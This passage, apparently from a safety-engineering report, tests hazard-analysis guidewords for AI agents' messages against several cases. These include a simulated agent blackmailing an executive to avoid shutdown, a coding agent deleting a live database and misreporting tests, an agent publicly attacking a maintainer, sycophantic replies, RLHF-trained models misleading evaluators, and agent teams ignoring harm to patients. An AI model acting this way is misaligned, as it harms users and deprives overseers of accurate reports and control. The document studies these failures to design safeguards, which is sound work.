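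HAZOP was at a disadvantage because the session lasted a day and two members of the project team attended, with no controller or pilot. The overlap still shows that a competent team can go through its guidewords and fill in a worksheet but miss half of the relevant human errors, without anything on the worksheet showing the omission. It does not show how often two HAZOP teams would agree, because EUROCONTROL was comparing two methods. STPA can have similar omissions, judging by the four language models that found between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions in one system.

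### Checking the list against cases

Agreement on categories is of little use if they leave out things agents do. Four cases, one of them simulated, test the guidewords for content that misleads, withholds information or applies pressure.

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which 16 models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned from company email that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair in most runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to avoid the shutdown. It later reported that its models from late 2025 onwards almost never sent such threats in these tests, though the scenario was famous by then and a model might recognise it.

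The other three cases happened in real use:

- In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Ye and colleagues quote the description of its replies as "overly flattering or agreeable".
- In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database. He said that it had also invented data and misreported test results, and had told him that the database could not be restored. He then restored it.
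- In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, turned down code from an AI agent. The agent published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

| Case | Guideword that would have prompted it | What the guidewords miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat to reveal an affair | Costly to refuse | "Disproportionate" would clear it |
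| Flattering replies | Unsupported, for undeserved praise | A flattering tone that makes no claim |
| False reports about tests and the database | False, unsupported | Nothing important |
| Public attack on a volunteer | Unsupported, for the accusations | The harm to the person attacked |

The false reports are the easiest to foresee. An analyst who asked "is anything in the message untrue?" about an agent's test summaries would have identified almost exactly the problem Lemkin described. STPA's standard prompt about incorrect feedback would also have led the analyst to it.

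The blackmail email reveals a mistake in how the guidewords for pressure fit together. An analyst would flag the email as "costly to refuse", but then clear it using "disproportionate", the guideword meant to decide such cases. The executive's fear is proportionate, because the agent can reveal the affair, and the email may also be true, complete and clear. The analyst also has to ask whether the agent itself would cause the harm from refusing, which is what separates a threat from a warning. The row for threats in the table of acts and faults would have prompted this question, so it should stay in the table even for agents that nobody expects to threaten anyone.

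Published lists have similar gaps, and they partly reflect what their makers expected models to do. Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion as related to but distinct from manipulation, so none of their eight cues is designed to cover blackmail. Kran and colleagues left fake urgency out of their benchmark because language models rarely used countdowns or limited offers, but Google DeepMind included false urgency in its list a year later.

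A list of guidewords that includes flattery also needs one for the opposite fault, withholding validation that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. But across the 500 conversations, seven of the eight then withheld deserved validation significantly more often, and about half of the new failures were severe. An analyst checking only for flattery would have counted that prompt as a complete success.

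The attack on Shambaugh fits none of the three categories well. Misleading, withholding and pressuring content all do harm by leading the reader to believe something false or make a bad decision. Readers of the blog post had nothing to decide, and the person harmed was Shambaugh. A post with only true statements about his private life could have hurt him as much. The nearest published category is Google DeepMind's cue for maligning people, but DeepMind treats maligning as a way of influencing the listener.

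The standard method handles this case better than the guidewords do. If an analyst lists "publish a post about a named person" as one of the agent's control actions, the word "provided" is enough to cover the hazard, and the company can forbid such posts or require someone to approve them without predicting their content. The analyst only has to realise that an agent deployed to write code can also publish blog posts.

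## Is a single message the right thing to judge?

Most of the labelling studies judged replies one at a time, and STPA treats control actions the same way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the four standard questions to each control action separately, and *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) gives each one its own table of contexts. This loses little when the command goes to a brake, because once the analyst knows the aircraft's speed and the state of the runway, the commands Autobrake sent a minute ago hardly matter. The effect of an email depends much more on who reads it, what they have read before and whether they check it.

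### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best evidence about recipients comes from medicine, where researchers can plant an error in AI advice and see how many doctors repeat it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

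The group with the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the first group were sound. If the sound ones helped both groups equally, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

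This trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before showing them the AI's. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI system called CORA. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

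In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. They had checked the advice, as a safety engineer would want, but often still gave up the right answer. But the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

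### How earlier advice affects trust

Readers may also trust a wrong message more because the previous ones were right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

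| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that the same wrong suggestion is more dangerous to some readers than to others. Every radiologist saw the ten good suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from them.

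Errors do less damage overall when they are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The error misled pathologists into adopting it in 12 of those cases, or 0.2% of all observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot.

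The experiments with frequent errors, however, suggest that STPA's worst-case assumption about recipients is realistic, even for trained readers who have time to check.

### Reading the explanation before the code

A message can also change how someone reads what they see next. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers a coding agent that submits its code with an explanation. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, then looks for confirmation that the code does what the agent intended, rather than evaluating it independently. The paper argues that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time.

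To find this problem, the study used not STPA but the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm when nothing has failed. Here, the explanation might be accurate, and the reviewer might have found the fault if they had seen the code without the explanation.

The study analyses public documents and does not measure the effect. It acknowledges that only developers have the data to show how severe the effect is in practice. The closest measurement for code is an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), in which people reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. Some segments were labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but scrutinised it in the same way. The experiment does not test the argument directly, because a label doesn't tell reviewers what the code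 is supposed to do.

Medical experiments on explanations give it little support. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three formats of AI advice. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. They followed it 80% of the time when the wrong diagnosis was at the top of a list of five possible diagnoses.

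The step-by-step reasoning therefore didn't make wrong advice more persuasive, but the list apparently did. The comparison is rough because the AI made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, and its top choice was wrong in 7 of the 20 with the list.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who got the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher than those who got it second, but the difference was not significant. That average includes cases where the advice was good, so it could hide some anchoring on bad advice. A software company could test this on its own reviewers by planting faults in code and showing the explanation first to only half of the reviewers. Permanently withholding the explanation might be unpopular. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish company, developers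 mostly preferred seeing an AI's review up front to asking for help when they wanted it.

### Evaluators who could not check

For a while, there also seemed to be evidence that ordinary training teaches models to exploit readers who can't check their answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. The models answered questions about long stories and attempted programming problems, and evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks.

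Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training set-up had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to about 87% of the questions. The program that scored its answers was never given the stories. After they restored the stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer learned to seem right while being wrong. When they removed the stories again, the newer model learned little, but it still did not learn to mislead.

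*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* retested only one setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. It also accepts that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. It includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say their set-up was realistic because people often lack the time to check long sources. The 2024 result is now weak evidence that standard training produces misleading messages. But a release manager who never opens the test log can reward the agent only for sounding right, much like the program that never saw the stories.

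### Five emails that each pass

Suppose the company adopts the rules that came out of the earlier analysis. Every release email must be true, list the tests that did not run, and say that the manager can hold the release. Then the server for the payment tests breaks down for five weeks. Every Friday the agent sends the same email:

> 412 tests passed. 38 payment tests did not run because their server is down. 4% of the payment code has changed since last week's version. You can release or hold.

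The manager releases each time, since 4% is a small change. If each week's changes affect a different part of the code, the untested share grows like this:

| Week | True? | Lists the skipped tests? | Says the manager can hold? | Payment code changed since the tests last ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12% |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16% |
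| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |

A check that looks at one email at a time passes all five, and by the last week a fifth of the payment code is live without a test. The five emails are identical, so a checker that reads only the text has to block the first or pass the last, and more guidewords wouldn't help.

### True replies that lead to a false belief

A chatbot can also mislead someone over many replies without stating anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it otherwise.

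If the user thinks the chatbot picks its facts at random, each misleading fact multiplies their odds on the false belief by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each helpful fact divides them by 1.5. Since 1.5^12 is about 130, the user becomes 99% sure of something false after hearing 12 more misleading facts than helpful ones.

A chatbot that picks at random mentions a misleading fact 40% of the time, so this rarely happens. A sycophantic one picks whichever fact best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. If that opinion is false, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which has probability

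1 − (3/5)^2 = 0.64.

True facts then push the user towards the false belief more often than away from it, and the user becomes more likely to express it again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. In one setting, the chatbot was sycophantic in one reply out of ten but could state only true facts, so a fact-checker would have passed every reply. The simulated users still became 99% sure of the false belief significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

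Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. A check on single messages would have flagged many of these, so they are not examples of harmless replies adding up to harm. But a check that flags four in five messages doesn't help anyone tell when a conversation became dangerous. The study also had no comparison group, so the figures don't show how common such messages are in harmless conversations.

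*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that models that seemed robust against single harmful requests became much more compliant when a user spread the same aim over several turns.

Researchers disagree about whether a checker should see the earlier messages. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the classifier received a description of the user's situation but not the conversation, so that earlier replies would not affect its classification. By contrast, the scoring scale in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) gives a negative score to replies that contain no harmful words but convey something harmful in the conversation as a whole. Hiding the history makes it easier to identify which reply was at fault, but the classifier could then tell the fifth release email from the first only if the description of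 the situation mentioned how long the tests had been down.

### Messages that another agent acts on

When the recipient is another AI agent, a report can have the effect of a command. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, explain how this works in the software they built to run teams of agents:

1. Each agent has a queue of events, which can be tasks or messages from other agents.
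2. A new event wakes the agent if it is idle.
3. The software adds the event to the text that the agent's language model reads.
4. The model responds, and the software carries out any tool calls in the response.

Suppose the test agent writes "38 payment tests are blocking the release". A manager would read this as a report. A deployment agent might respond by switching the tests off, even though the test agent didn't ask for that and has no authority over the deployment agent.

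Under STPA's worst-case assumption, an analyst should treat a message to an agent as a possible trigger for every tool that agent has. This is easier than predicting what a person will do. If the deployment agent can release a version, withdraw one, change the test settings or email customers, the analyst has four actions to check. The last check is open-ended again, because the email could say anything, and the mistake can spread further. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgement may become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning.

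### Teams in which nobody fixes the problem

Srinivasan and colleagues also found that a team of agents can be less safe than a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

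Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they found that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

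The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of the gain came from agents testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
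| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. The project manager wrote the document, which set out what a safe system had to do. It seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to focus on safety.

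Having both a lead and a document was also the most reliable remedy when agents built a news recommender, although failures to test and fix explained less of the gap there. The experiments used only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour.

This can happen even when every message is good. "Write the module that reads patient records" is fine as an instruction, and so are seven others like it. The hazard is that none of them makes anyone responsible for the complete program. STPA can find this gap when the analyst draws the control structure and asks who is responsible for each safety constraint, before looking at any message. Appointing a safety lead adds the missing controller.

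### Putting the history into the context

A defender of STPA can reply that earlier messages and the recipient's state are part of the context, since they are actual conditions when the agent sends its message. This works well for the five emails. The entry becomes "the AI agent provides a release email that gives only the past week's changes to the payment code, while the payment tests have not run for several versions." Anyone with the release records can check this entry. The same approach covers the agent that sends a deadline warning twelve times in an hour, because a program can count the warnings.

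Both cases are manageable because one number stands in for the whole history, much as a train's speed stands in for everything the driver did earlier. Thomas's method of combining variables, which *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) builds on, can then handle messages too. An analyst might use four variables:

- versions released since the payment tests last ran: none, one or several
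- warnings sent in the past hour: none, one or several
- recipient: the manager or the deployment agent
- whether the recipient can see the test log: yes or no

These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 contexts, which is a reasonable number to go through.

Without such a summary, the number of contexts grows very quickly. The simple form with three fields allowed 27 kinds of release email, so there are 27^5 = 14,348,907 sequences of five. If order doesn't matter, there are still 169,911 combinations. Neither count includes differences in what the emails say outside the three fields.

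The recipient's state is harder to include because no program can look it up. If the manager already believes that another team tests payments every night, an analyst can reasonably include that belief as part of the situation the email arrives in, whereas the agent's own false beliefs belong among the causes. Rismani and colleagues similarly found that whether an AI system's action was unsafe often depended on its social setting as well as on technical timing.

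An analyst can use observable substitutes, such as whether the manager has opened the test log or how many recommendations in a row they have approved. The mammogram experiment suggests that a run of good advice could matter, but it doesn't show how many good recommendations it takes before a manager stops checking.

Selective use of true facts can be checked for if there is a record of what the agent could have mentioned. For the release agent, a program can compare the faults in the test log with the faults in its emails, and flag an agent that keeps leaving out the serious ones. A general assistant discussing vaccines has no such log. Someone would have to list the important facts on every subject a user might raise, which would make the context as open-ended as the replies.

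The analyst could also treat a whole conversation as one continuous control action. STPA's question about duration, which did not apply to a single email, would then be useful. The company could, for example, require a person to review any conversation that passes a certain length. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations, which gives some reason to try this. But they couldn't tell whether such claims prolong conversations or result from their length, so their data don't show where to set the limit.
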